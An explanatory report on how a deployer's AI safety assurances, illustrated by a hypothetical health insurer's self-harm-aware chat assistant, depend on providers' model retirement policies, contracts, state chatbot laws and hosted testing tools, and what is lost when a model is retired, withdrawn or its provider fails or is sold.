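# What happens to safety commitments when an AI provider fails, is acquired or retires a model

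## How a deployed AI system depends on its provider

Most organisations that offer an AI chat assistant or a document checker rent the model inside it instead of training their own. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a large language model (a program that learns from text to produce text), runs it on its own computers and charges other organisations to send it requests. The company that makes the model available is the provider. The organisation that builds the model into a product, and answers to the people who use it, is the deployer. In this arrangement the provider keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, but a deployer without them can use it only by sending requests to the provider's address with an account key.

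Ordinary software has suppliers too, but a deployer can usually keep an old copy of a program library and go on running it. A hosted model allows nothing of the kind, as Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, points out: it is a service with an expiry date that the provider controls, and from that date every request fails. Providers do let deployers choose a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a model that they can name in their code. OpenAI, for instance, lists "gpt-5-2025-08-07" beside the general name "gpt-5". Naming the snapshot protects the product from a quiet change of version. It does nothing to keep the model alive, and both of those names have the same shutdown date, 11 December 2026. Until that day the model is deprecated, meaning that it still works but its provider has announced its retirement. Afterwards it is retired and no longer answers ordinary requests. (OpenAI's own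 label for a retired model is "shutdown".)

A deployer's safety assurances, which are its grounds for believing that its product is safe, depend on the same model. They may include the deployer's own test results, a safety report from the provider and live monitoring of conversations. There are also safety commitments, which are promises about safe conduct that a company makes in a public policy, a contract, a settlement or a filing with a regulator.

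### The example: a health insurer's assistant

A hypothetical health insurer has a chat assistant on its website. Members ask it whether their plan covers a treatment, why a claim failed or where to find a doctor, and it handles 10,000 conversations a day. Some users are ill or in debt, and a few are thinking of harming themselves. The insurer therefore requires the assistant to recognise signs that someone may self-harm, give them a crisis line number and pass the conversation to a nurse. The assistant runs on one dated snapshot of a hosted model, and the insurer sends the model its written instructions with every conversation.

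If one in 1,000 of the assistant's 10,000 daily conversations shows signs of risk, that makes ten a day. An assistant that recognises 95% of them misses one person every two days on average. At 90% it misses one a day. A new model with the lower rate would double the number of people missed, while the other 9,990 daily conversations stayed the same or even improved. Satisfaction scores would probably not reveal the difference, so the insurer has to test for it, and each result applies only to the model snapshot tested.

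### Three routes to a model

The insurer could send its requests directly to the provider's interface, usually called an API. The assistant then depends on that one company, and stops working when the company switches off the model or goes out of business.

An insurer could also buy access through a cloud company that resells the model, but the company that bills it may not be the one that controls the service. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on two services: Amazon Bedrock, which is AWS's own, and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates and AWS bills for. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, while Claude Platform on AWS follows Anthropic's. Two insurers that buy the same model through AWS could therefore lose it on different days. Among other resellers, DigitalOcean may adjust its retirement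 windows to match the schedule of a model's maker, and Microsoft reserves the right to make an emergency retirement, with shortened notice, if a model has compliance or security problems.

Buying a model through a reseller may not protect a deployer when the maker is in trouble. On 12 June 2026, three days after the AWS announcement, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. Buying through AWS made no difference, because Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, as Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reports. Anthropic's other models kept working, and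 Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. An insolvency might go differently, since the reseller might be able and willing to keep the model running. Its right to do so would depend on its agreement with the maker, which deployers do not normally see.

Who holds the records after something goes wrong also depends on how the customer accesses the model. Under one setting described in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff may review conversations stored on Bedrock, but the model's maker neither reviews nor receives them. An insurer investigating a missed warning sign under that setting would have to ask AWS for the records.

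The remaining route is to use a model whose provider publishes the weights as downloadable files, as some do. The insurer, or a hosting company it hires, runs its own copy, which keeps working whatever happens to the provider. The insurer then becomes responsible for the computers, security and monitoring. It may also get fewer safeguards than it expects, because some of a hosted model's safeguards can be separate from its weights. AWS describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who had only the weights of a model like Fable 5 would have to rebuild those classifiers.

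### Four carriers of safety

When the insurer's managers talk about "the provider's safety", they may mean a public policy, a contract, a legal duty or a measured property of one model snapshot. A different party enforces each of the first three, and no one enforces the fourth.

Anthropic's public *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It does not give customers access to retired models, and it guarantees nothing after the company ceases to exist. The main enforcer of such promises in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* argues that the FTC could enforce the safety pledges that technology companies gave the White House in July 2023,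 but concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" left the companies leeway. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It describes a July 2026 proposal, which was not final, in which the FTC maintained that AI products are not exempt.

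The FTC has acted on safety claims before, including allegedly false claims that an AI moderation program filtered out cyberbullying (FTC, 2025). That case concerned what a product could already do. It is harder to accuse a company of deception when it openly drops a promise about the future. Private parties also cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the insurer could only complain to the agency and wait for it to act.

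An insurer can enforce its contract with a provider itself, but standard terms give it little to enforce. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company supplies its service "as is", leaves the customer to judge whether the outputs suit its purpose, and may end the agreement on 30 days' notice. It may also suspend access when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Disputes go to arbitration. For most claims, the customer can recover no more than the last 12 months' fees, and it cannot recover the cost of buying a substitute. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement lets the customer terminate if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but this is of limited use to an insurer that wants the old behaviour back.

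A clause in Anthropic's terms makes them, together with the documents they incorporate, the parties' entire understanding about the service. The documents it lists include the usage policy and the price list, but not the retirement policy or the promise to preserve weights. An insurer that wants to rely on either of those last two would do better to have it written into a signed agreement, if the insurer has the bargaining power to get one.

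Legal duties bind a company whether or not it has promised anything, and providers and deployers each have their own. California's SB 53 applies to the largest developers of advanced models. Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, such a developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published safety framework. The framework is therefore legally enforceable, though the developer writes it and can revise it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case over the framework, and the insurer can enforce neither the framework nor the reporting duty.

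A company that operates a chatbot has its own duties under state chatbot laws. Eleven states had passed such laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), and the laws typically require controls for expressions of self-harm. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol on suicide and self-harm, which it must also publish. Earlier AI laws relied mainly on attorneys general for enforcement. Several of the newer ones, including those in Oregon and Washington, let individuals sue for statutory damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

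An insurer's assistant may count as a companion under the Oregon and Washington laws. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* finds the laws unclear about customer-service bots that remember users and personalise their answers, so a cautious insurer would assume that the duty applies. If it does, the duty remains after the provider is gone, because it falls on whoever operates the chatbot.

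The remaining property is the measured one, which nobody can enforce. If the insurer finds that its assistant recognises 95 of 100 test conversations about self-harm, that result applies only to one snapshot of the model under one set of instructions and settings. No provider promised that figure, and none is obliged to match it with a successor model. The settings may not carry over either. Anthropic has removed "temperature", a control over how much a model's answers vary, from the newest version of its API, and a request that includes it returns an error. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models, which deployers have trained further on their own examples, together with the base model. The testing tools can also disappear. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for its hosted evaluation service, so an insurer that kept its tests there had to move them elsewhere.

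### Four events that break the dependence

Providers routinely retire models on a schedule. In a scheduled retirement, the provider announces a date, recommends a replacement and switches the old model off after a notice period of about two weeks to six months or more, depending on the provider and the kind of model. In a forced withdrawal, a model is removed without that notice because of an outside order or an emergency, as happened to Fable 5. Providers' policies allow for this. For example, OpenAI's minimum notice periods apply only "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

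An insolvent provider cannot pay its debts. It may close or keep operating under Chapter 11, the US procedure in which a bankrupt company reorganises or sells itself. The chatbot company Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In an acquisition, another company buys the provider or its business. Anthropic's terms allow it to transfer a customer's contract to the buyer of substantially all its business without asking the customer. The buyer takes over Anthropic's obligations and its right to change the terms on 30 days' notice.

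| Event | Safety assurances | Consistent behaviour | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | Old test results stop applying on a known date. The deployer can test the replacement before then. | Behaviour changes when the deployer switches. Until the retirement date it can run both models side by side. | The provider's staff remain, but the deployer can no longer rerun the old model to reproduce a failure. |
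| Forced withdrawal | Assurances for the model lose their use at once. Only a second model that the deployer tested earlier has any. | Service stops within hours. The model may come back weeks later, or never. | The provider still exists but has every customer asking at the same time, and may not know the reasons itself. |
| Insolvency | Test results hold while the same snapshot runs. Promised monitoring and fixes depend on money and staff. | The model may run unchanged for months, or stop when the cash does. | Safety staff may leave, and records may pass to a buyer or disappear. |
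| Acquisition | Test results hold until the buyer changes the model or its filters. The buyer may rewrite public policies. | Often nothing changes on the day of the sale. Later changes follow the buyer's plans. | Contacts change, and the people who knew the model may not move with it. |

The events can also follow one another. A provider that runs out of money may sell itself, and the buyer may then retire the models it does not want. The insurer could therefore face three of the events in the table within a year and deal with different people each time. If it ran downloaded weights, it would avoid most of the changes in behaviour, since no provider can switch off its copy. But when the assistant missed a warning sign, the insurer's own staff would have to find the cause.

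## Listing the safety assurances that would be lost

To find out which safety assurances it could lose, a deployer can trace one difficult conversation through its system. At the health insurer, a member asks why a claim failed and adds that there is no point in going on. The insurer's software attaches its written instructions and sends the message to the provider. A filter may screen the message before the model reads it. The model answers, another filter may screen the answer, and the insurer's software passes the conversation to a nurse. The insurer should list every part that has to work for the nurse to receive that conversation. It should also list anything it could use to show afterwards that those parts worked, such as test results and logs.

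The insurer notes whether each assurance on the list depends on the model snapshot, the company behind it, a contract or a law. It then asks whether the assurance would still hold immediately after a scheduled retirement, a forced withdrawal, an insolvency or an acquisition.

### What each layer depends on

Providers train their models to decline some requests and to respond carefully to signs of distress. These behaviors are part of the weights, so they disappear with the snapshot. The successor has its own, but it may miss the kind of indirect remark that the insurer's members make. Other deployers have the same worry. One used the title of a November 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum to ask the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "genuine behavioral replacement".

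Input and output filters depend on the provider, which can change them while the snapshot stays the same or retire them on a separate schedule. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company retired a filter called text-moderation on 27 October 2025, after six months' notice. All three names that deployers could use to call it, including "text-moderation-stable" and "text-moderation-latest", stopped working that day. Anyone who had tuned a blocking threshold to the old filter had to retune it for the replacement.

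An insurer can also run filters itself. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) describes Guardrails, an open-source set of checks that can hide personal data and detect attempts to make a model break its rules. Deployers could place these checks inside Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling AI workflows. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder to close on 30 November 2026, but deployers can also run Guardrails on its own. A copy on the insurer's computers would remain available after any of the four events, though any check that calls a hosted model would still need that model.

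The insurer's instructions are its own text, and it can keep them if it has a copy. OpenAI used to store instructions for customers as "reusable prompts", which an application fetched by an identifier. It set the same closing date for that service and told developers to move the text into their own code. Even if the insurer saves the text, another model may follow it differently, because the insurer adjusted it by trial and error against one snapshot.

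Through misuse monitoring, the provider looks for customers or intruders who use its models for fraud, hacking or other banned purposes. This monitoring depends on the company and on the usage rules in the contract. It normally continues when one model retires, because the provider watches accounts as well as models. This entry is the hardest for the insurer to fill in, because the insurer sees almost none of the provider's monitoring. It can ask the provider what would trigger a warning to the customer and who would send it. The insurer's own monitoring, such as having a nurse read a sample of conversations each week, continues whatever happens to the provider.

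Logs are listed separately because a provider can lose them without any of the four events occurring. In early 2026 OpenAI lost some customers' audit-log entries, including records of who had created, changed or deleted API keys. Its cloud supplier had no detailed history of the database, and OpenAI's own pipelines had not stored all of it, so the company could plan only a partial recovery. An insurer investigating a stolen key would have needed those entries, so it should copy logs to its own storage as they arrive, subject to the privacy rules on health data.

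The last layer is the provider's safety report, often called a system card, which gives the results of the provider's own tests on a particular model. Once the model is gone, the report no longer describes anything in the product. Even while the model runs, the report is indirect evidence, because the provider did not test the model with the insurer's instructions or on the insurer's members. The insurer should still save a copy, since a bankrupt company's website may go offline.

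If the insurer buys directly from the provider, its completed table might look like this. The last row applies if a state chatbot law covers the assistant.

| Layer | Depends on | Scheduled retirement | Forced withdrawal | Insolvency | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Snapshot | Lost on the shutdown date | Lost within hours | Remain while the model runs | Remain until the buyer retires the model |
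| Provider's filters | Company | Usually continue, but need retesting with the new model | Continue on the provider's other models | Need money and staff | Buyer may change them |
| Fine-tuned version, if any | Snapshot and company | Lost with the base model | Lost with the base model | Lost if the service closes | Remains until the buyer retires the base |
| Written instructions | Insurer, if it holds the text | Text survives, effect needs retesting | Text survives, effect on the fallback needs earlier testing | Survive | Survive |
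| Provider's misuse monitoring | Company and contract | Continues | Continues on other models | May lapse without notice | Buyer sets the rules |
| Test cases | Insurer, if it holds them | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Hosted testing tool | Company | May close on a different date | Probably continues | Lost if the service closes | Buyer may close it |
| Logs held by the provider | Company and contract | Remain for the agreed period | Remain for the agreed period | May pass to a buyer or disappear | Pass to the buyer |
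| Provider's safety report | Snapshot | Describes a model no longer in use | Describes a model no longer in use | Valid while the model is unchanged | Valid while the model is unchanged |
| Duty to have a self-harm protocol | Law | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The law requires only the item in the last row to continue, so the insurer must still have a working protocol even when several of the tools that support it are gone.

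### Why fine-tuned models end with their base

Suppose the insurer had fine-tuned its model on conversations labelled by nurses, and that this extra training had raised its recognition of self-harm to 95%. The insurer would have no copy of the fine-tuned model, though it might think of the model as its own, because the provider stores and runs it. With common methods, fine-tuning produces only a small set of adjustments to the base model's weights, which cannot work without the whole base model. The provider would therefore have to keep the base model running to keep even one customer's version available.

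OpenAI gives no engineering reason for retiring fine-tuned models together with their base models. It scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, among others, for removal on 23 October 2026. Fine-tuned versions of two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were to be removed only 25 days after their base models. OpenAI recommended replacing fine-tuned GPT-4 with plain GPT-5.5, which had none of the customer's training.

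Deployers could easily have misread the notices. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found a sentence on the same page saying that a deprecation did not affect fine-tuned models, but it came from announcements made in 2023 and did not apply to the 2026 removals. A newer sentence said that fine-tuned models would work until OpenAI "deprecated" the base model. By OpenAI's own definition, it had deprecated those base models in April, yet the models still worked in October. An insurer should therefore use the date in the row for its own base model and ignore general statements elsewhere on the page.

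OpenAI is also phasing out the obvious remedy, retraining on a newer base. From 7 May 2026 it refused new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it extended the refusal to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Under its current schedule, OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots eight days later, on 14 January. An insurer that waited for its fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to stop working before training a successor would be too late. A successor trained just before the deadline would work only until OpenAI retired its base model.

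The insurer can keep the training examples, the nurses' labels and a record of the settings. It could use them to fine-tune a model from another provider, or one with downloadable weights, and then run the tests again on the new model.

### The end of OpenAI Evals

Evals was OpenAI's hosted service for testing models. Customers supplied test cases and graders, the rules or programs that decide whether an answer passes. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a model sorts support tickets into hardware, software and other, and a grader compares each answer with a human's label. The insurer could have loaded 100 conversations and had a grader check that the model's reply to each risky one included a crisis line number.

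OpenAI was still expanding Evals in October 2025, when it added tools for building test sets, grading whole workflows and testing other companies' models. On 3 June 2026, it announced that it would close the product. Existing tests became read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API were due to shut down on 30 November.

OpenAI recommended the tool Promptfoo instead. In a migration guide published the same day, OpenAI (2026) tells customers to recreate each test by hand, putting the instructions, choice of model, cases and pass criteria in a file that they keep. An advantage is that the tests can then be stored with the application's code and run on the customer's own machines. OpenAI also warns that similarity-based scores may differ between the two systems. Customers should check any recreated grader before relying on it, particularly one that uses a language model as the judge.

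That warning matters for regression tests, which run the same cases on an old and a new model to find behaviour that got worse. If the old model passed 95 cases in Evals and the new one passes 91 in Promptfoo, the model may have become worse or the grader may have become stricter. The insurer can find out which by running the recreated grader on its saved answers from the old model. If only 91 of those answers pass, the grader accounts for the drop.

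Some customers had trouble exporting their tests. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user cboisen reported that the guide mentioned a button for exporting a ready-to-run Promptfoo file, but that the button was missing. The available export was a list of results. Someone replied that the list helps compare past runs but lacks the information needed to rerun the test, and that some kinds of test could not be exported in runnable form.

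OpenAI also shuts down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, eleven days after Evals. A customer that tests GPT-5 in Evals therefore has to rebuild its tests and replace its model within the same six months. The safest order is to rebuild the tests first, while the old model and tool are still available to check that the new grader gives the same verdicts.

A customer that did nothing might not notice that its tests had stopped running. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) warns that a test that never ran can be harder to spot than a failed one, because the release pipeline, the software that checks a new version of a product before it goes live, may still show a pass. If the pipeline treats a missing result as "no failures found", the insurer could release an untested assistant and believe that it had passed. The pipeline should instead block the release unless all 100 self-harm cases have returned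 a result.

### A test tool owned by the provider under test

OpenAI had agreed to buy the company behind Promptfoo three months before it sent Evals customers to the tool. OpenAI (2026) announced the deal on 9 March, subject to the usual closing conditions. It planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would stay open source and "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". They said that 130,000 developers used it each month and that it had customers at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500.

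The insurer still has good reasons to use Promptfoo. Anyone can read the code that does the scoring, and the tests run from a file on the customer's own computer. If OpenAI later drops support for a competitor's models, the insurer can keep using today's version. The tool also has so many users that someone would probably notice a crude attempt to bias it. Promptfoo had 23 staff before the sale, and OpenAI can pay for more work on the tool than a company of that size could.

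The case against rests on OpenAI's incentives, not on a documented biased score. OpenAI profits when its models do well in comparisons and when customers stay. It could favour itself without changing the scoring code, for example by adding support for rival models late or by updating the simulated attacks that its own models already resist. A frozen copy protects the insurer from unwelcome changes, but its attacks go out of date. The founders' promise has no end date and states no remedy if it is broken. OpenAI also has a short record with this kind of feature. It added tests of other companies' models to Evals in October 2025 and scheduled the whole product to close 14 months after that.

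OpenAI treats the independence of its models' outside assessors as a concern. Its paper *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes work by four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, under protocols that cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A customer choosing a test tool has no comparable protection unless it arranges its own.

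Who owns the testing tool matters little for the insurer's most important test, because a person could check 100 transcripts by hand in a day or so to see whether the assistant gave the crisis line number and alerted a nurse. Ownership matters more when the tool invents the attacks or a language model judges the answers. In those cases, the insurer would do well to use a judge from a different company than the one under test, and to have nurses mark a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. A judge model is also a snapshot with a retirement date, so the inventory should list it separately.

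### Other safety tools that closed

Google's Perspective API shows how much can depend on one free filter. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to score how "toxic" a text is, from 0 to 1. Publishers including the *New York Times* used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that it will not offer direct migration support. It attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

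Researchers had also relied on Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it, and found that Jigsaw had retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. The paper cites an experiment in which other researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. After the shutdown nobody can rerun either version to check. Hartmann and colleagues therefore saved and released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

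A deployer can do the same on a smaller scale by running its own test cases through a filter that is due to be retired and keeping the scores, so it can see where a replacement disagrees. The replacement will often be a general language model, which will also be retired eventually. Participants suggest using one in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread on the site of the forum-software company Discourse. One participant had found Gemini Flash 2.0 no longer good enough for their community, and another replied that it was already several versions old and suggested the current one.

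Two independent companies that sold testing and record-keeping tools closed their services after deals with AI developers. Humanloop helped businesses manage instructions, test AI applications and monitor them in use. Its customers learned of the closure from an email, which BillinghamJ posted publicly in *Tell HN*. The email said that Humanloop was being acquired, without naming the buyer, and that it would delete all customer data from its servers and backups soon after closing. Humanloop (2025) named Anthropic on 13 August 2025 and closed the platform 26 days later, on 8 September. Anthropic had hired the founders and several staff. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Anthropic had not technically acquired the company's assets, but customers still lost the service.

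Neptune kept records of how AI models were trained, including settings, measurements and files. It served more as a store of evidence than as a safety tool, because a deployer that trains its own model needs such records to show which data and settings produced it. OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune in December 2025 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025), planned to keep the tools for itself and wind down other customers' access. Neptune (2025) gave users of its hosted service three months, published export guides and said it would not pass customer content to OpenAI. It warned in its documentation that exports could take "days to weeks". The service closed on 6 March 2026, and the company permanently deleted everything still stored there, according to its *Service shutdown overview*.

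Customers who ran Neptune on their own computers had more flexibility, since the company negotiated a transition with each of them. But Neptune planned to delete the installation files from its public store on 8 March. A customer that had not downloaded them by then could keep a working copy running but might be unable to reinstall it after a fault. The insurer's inventory should therefore record where the installation files for each self-hosted tool are stored and when someone last tested a reinstallation from them.

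## What providers promise when they retire a model

Most of the dates in the insurer's inventory come from the retirement policies in providers' online documentation. A policy lists the stages a model goes through and the minimum notice the provider will give before switching it off. Some providers also give a date before which they will not retire a particular model.

The table compares policies that five companies published, mostly in 2026. Amazon has two policies for its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched there from 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones. Google's row combines Kim's summary of the company's policy with Google's terms for its cloud service. Microsoft sets a retirement date when it launches a model. The 60-day minimum in its row comes from the company's 2025 wording.

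| Company | Stages | Minimum notice | Exceptions and room to move | Earliest retirement date | Do a reseller's dates differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active, deprecated, shutdown | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns | None for active models | Yes on Microsoft's service. Bedrock follows OpenAI's terms for GPT-6.1 Sol |
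| Anthropic | Active, legacy, deprecated, retired | 60 days for publicly released models | No exception stated, but dates are "tentative" | "Not sooner than" date for each active model, usually a year after release | They can, on Bedrock and on the service that Google manages |
| Google | Preview, stable, retired | 2 weeks for previews. Stable models have an "earliest" date instead | Google has moved a firm date | Given for some models. Gemini 3.5 Flash had none in May 2026 | Google sets its own dates for the Claude models it manages |
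| Amazon Bedrock, newer models | Active, legacy, end-of-life | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | GPT-6.1 Sol carries OpenAI's safety exception | On the model's information card, where one applies | Yes, and only Bedrock's dates count there |
| Amazon Bedrock, older models | Active, legacy, end-of-life | 6 months | Price may rise after 3 months | 12 months after launch on Bedrock | Yes, and only Bedrock's dates count there |
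| Microsoft | Preview, generally available, legacy, deprecated, retired | 60 days for generally available models | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems | 18 months after launch, with exceptions | Yes, sometimes earlier than the maker's |

The labels can mislead anyone who buys from more than one company, because providers define them differently. Anthropic calls a model "legacy" when it no longer gets updates but has no retirement date yet, whereas AWS uses the same word on Bedrock for a model whose retirement it has already scheduled. Microsoft closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and calls it "deprecated" from then on. The insurer should therefore record the retirement date rather than rely on the label.

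### Three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would stop working in its API on 14 January 2027, 92 days later. OpenAI had already promised six months' notice for generally available models in the version of its policy that was online in August.

OpenAI's deprecations page does not explain the difference. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the short notice within a week and found no reason for it in the entry. The date was unchanged on 26 November, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

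The safety exception could cover these models, but OpenAI does not invoke it, and the neighbouring entries suggest no clear rule. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given GPT-5.1 six months' notice. It also gave six months to GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised variant for which it promises only three. Age might be the reason, since the older of the two GPT-4o snapshots will have run for 29 months by January, but the policy has no exception for old models.

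OpenAI also changed the policy between August and November. In August it promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if a safety or compliance concern forced an early retirement. By November it had dropped that sentence and moved image-generation models into the three-month class. On 10 November it gave one of them, gpt-image-2, three months' notice, whereas the image models it deprecated in June had received six.

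OpenAI can also bring forward dates it has already published. It has moved the final cutoff for new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027 to 15 December 2026. An insurer that had planned its last fine-tuning run for early January would have to start it by mid-December instead.

The policy gives customers no remedy if the notice is shorter than promised. The insurer would be wise to save dated copies of the policy page and to plan for three months' notice from OpenAI, even where the policy specifies six.

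### Anthropic's 60 days

Anthropic promises less notice than OpenAI, and every retirement it lists has met the promise. In the first half of 2025 it gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3, far more than the minimum. But every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with only 60 to 62 days' notice, including that of Claude Opus 4.5, which it announced on 23 November 2026 for 22 January 2027. Kim found that when notice was shorter, more deployers switched only after the old model had stopped.

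The "not sooner than" dates make up for some of this. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and says it will not retire the model before 9 June 2027. OpenAI gives no such date for its active models, and its six months of notice could in theory begin the day after launch. An insurer choosing a new model is therefore assured of at least a year of use from Anthropic, compared with six months from OpenAI. For an older model, OpenAI's assurance can be the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5's earliest retirement date was 15 October 2026. The model was still active in early December, but a deployer using it could count on only 60 more days.

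Anthropic lists retirement dates in a column headed "Tentative retirement date", and an outside order can override them, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 three days after its launch showed. Anthropic's retirement policy states no exception for such orders, but that made no difference to customers.

### When a reseller's dates differ

Some deployers have several extra months to use a retired model because they get it through Bedrock. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platform on 30 November 2026, but AWS will keep it until 8 April 2027. For Claude Opus 4.1, the corresponding dates are 5 August 2026 and 8 January 2027. The extra time may cost more. After at least three months in the legacy stage, an older Bedrock model enters what AWS calls public extended access, during which the model's maker can raise the price. For Sonnet 4.5, this period begins on 8 January 2027.

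AWS's policy is to keep an older model in the legacy stage for at least six months, but some notice periods in its schedule appear shorter. In the Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore regions, Claude 3 Haiku has a legacy date of 10 October 2026 and an end date of 13 November, only 34 days later. AWS doesn't explain this in the schedule. The same model had the full six months in most other regions, so a deployer has to check the dates for its region as well as its model.

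On Bedrock, existing customers may also lose access to a model in the legacy stage if they don't use it for 15 days. An insurer that had tested such a model and kept it unused as a fallback might find that it had lost access when it needed the model. Sending a small test request on a schedule would presumably prevent this.

Microsoft's retirement date for a model can be earlier than the developer's. Its mid-2026 schedule listed 14 October 2026 for GPT-4.1, exactly 18 months after the date in the snapshot's name and three months before OpenAI's retirement date for the same snapshot. An insurer that read only OpenAI's page would have missed Microsoft's earlier date.

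Providers also differ in what happens on the retirement date. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS let requests to a retired model fail. According to the vendor Private DevOps, Microsoft automatically upgrades standard deployments of GPT-4o, region by region, while deployments with reserved capacity or with automatic upgrades switched off return an error. Google seems to be moving in the same direction as Microsoft. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* summarises a Google announcement of 1 December 2026 about "automatic routing" for its Gemini 2.5 models, under which existing integrations may continue to work.

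For the insurer's assistant, automatic replacement could be worse than a failed request, although it is better for many products because it keeps them running. When a request fails, the software can show the crisis line number and call a nurse, but a replacement model answers without triggering an error, so members in distress talk to a model that nobody at the insurer has tested. The insurer should find out whether its contract provides for failed requests or automatic replacement. Where it has the choice, it should switch off automatic upgrades and build a safe response to the error.

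Notices can also fail to reach the right person. Anthropic emails customers who use the model on its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check retirement dates "instead of relying on an email". Under Microsoft's 2025 wording, notices go from an unmonitored mailbox to people with certain roles on the account. OpenAI sends emails too, but also offers a more dependable method, which is for software to request a list of models from the API and read a shutdown date from each entry. The insurer could run that check every night and raise an alert when a date appears.

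### What the policies leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their policies by saying that they retire old models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive. Neither they nor AWS promise that a recommended replacement will behave as safely as the old model in a particular product. Google says only that its newest stable models tend to perform better and do more. Microsoft commits to a period in which the old and new models are both available, so that customers can test one against the other. This overlap is useful, but it leaves customers to judge safety entirely on their own.

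Providers also give little advice on checking safety during a migration. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests on both models and compare "outputs, latency, and cost". Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. A careful insurer would include its self-harm cases among the representative requests, but one that followed OpenAI's list literally could finish the comparison without checking safety.

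A provider's recommendation of a replacement is also a weaker endorsement than it sounds. OpenAI recommends the same model, GPT-6 Luna, to replace GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the two smaller versions, although those models did not all behave alike. According to Digital Matters, Luna reasons before it answers by default, which can slow replies and break older code that relies on the model to call other software. The recommendation can also change during the notice period. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to users of GPT-5, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. An insurer that had spent the autumn testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still switch to it, because OpenAI does not require anyone to follow its newest recommendation, but that model would be closer to retirement than GPT-6.1 Sol.

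A general promise of equal safety would be hard for providers to keep. OpenAI, for example, has never seen the insurer's written instructions or its 100 test conversations. Sometimes a provider changes a model's behaviour on purpose because the old behaviour was a problem. A narrower promise looks feasible. With each retirement notice, the provider could publish the results of the old model and its replacement on the same safety tests, including tests on self-harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS do not offer this in their retirement policies.

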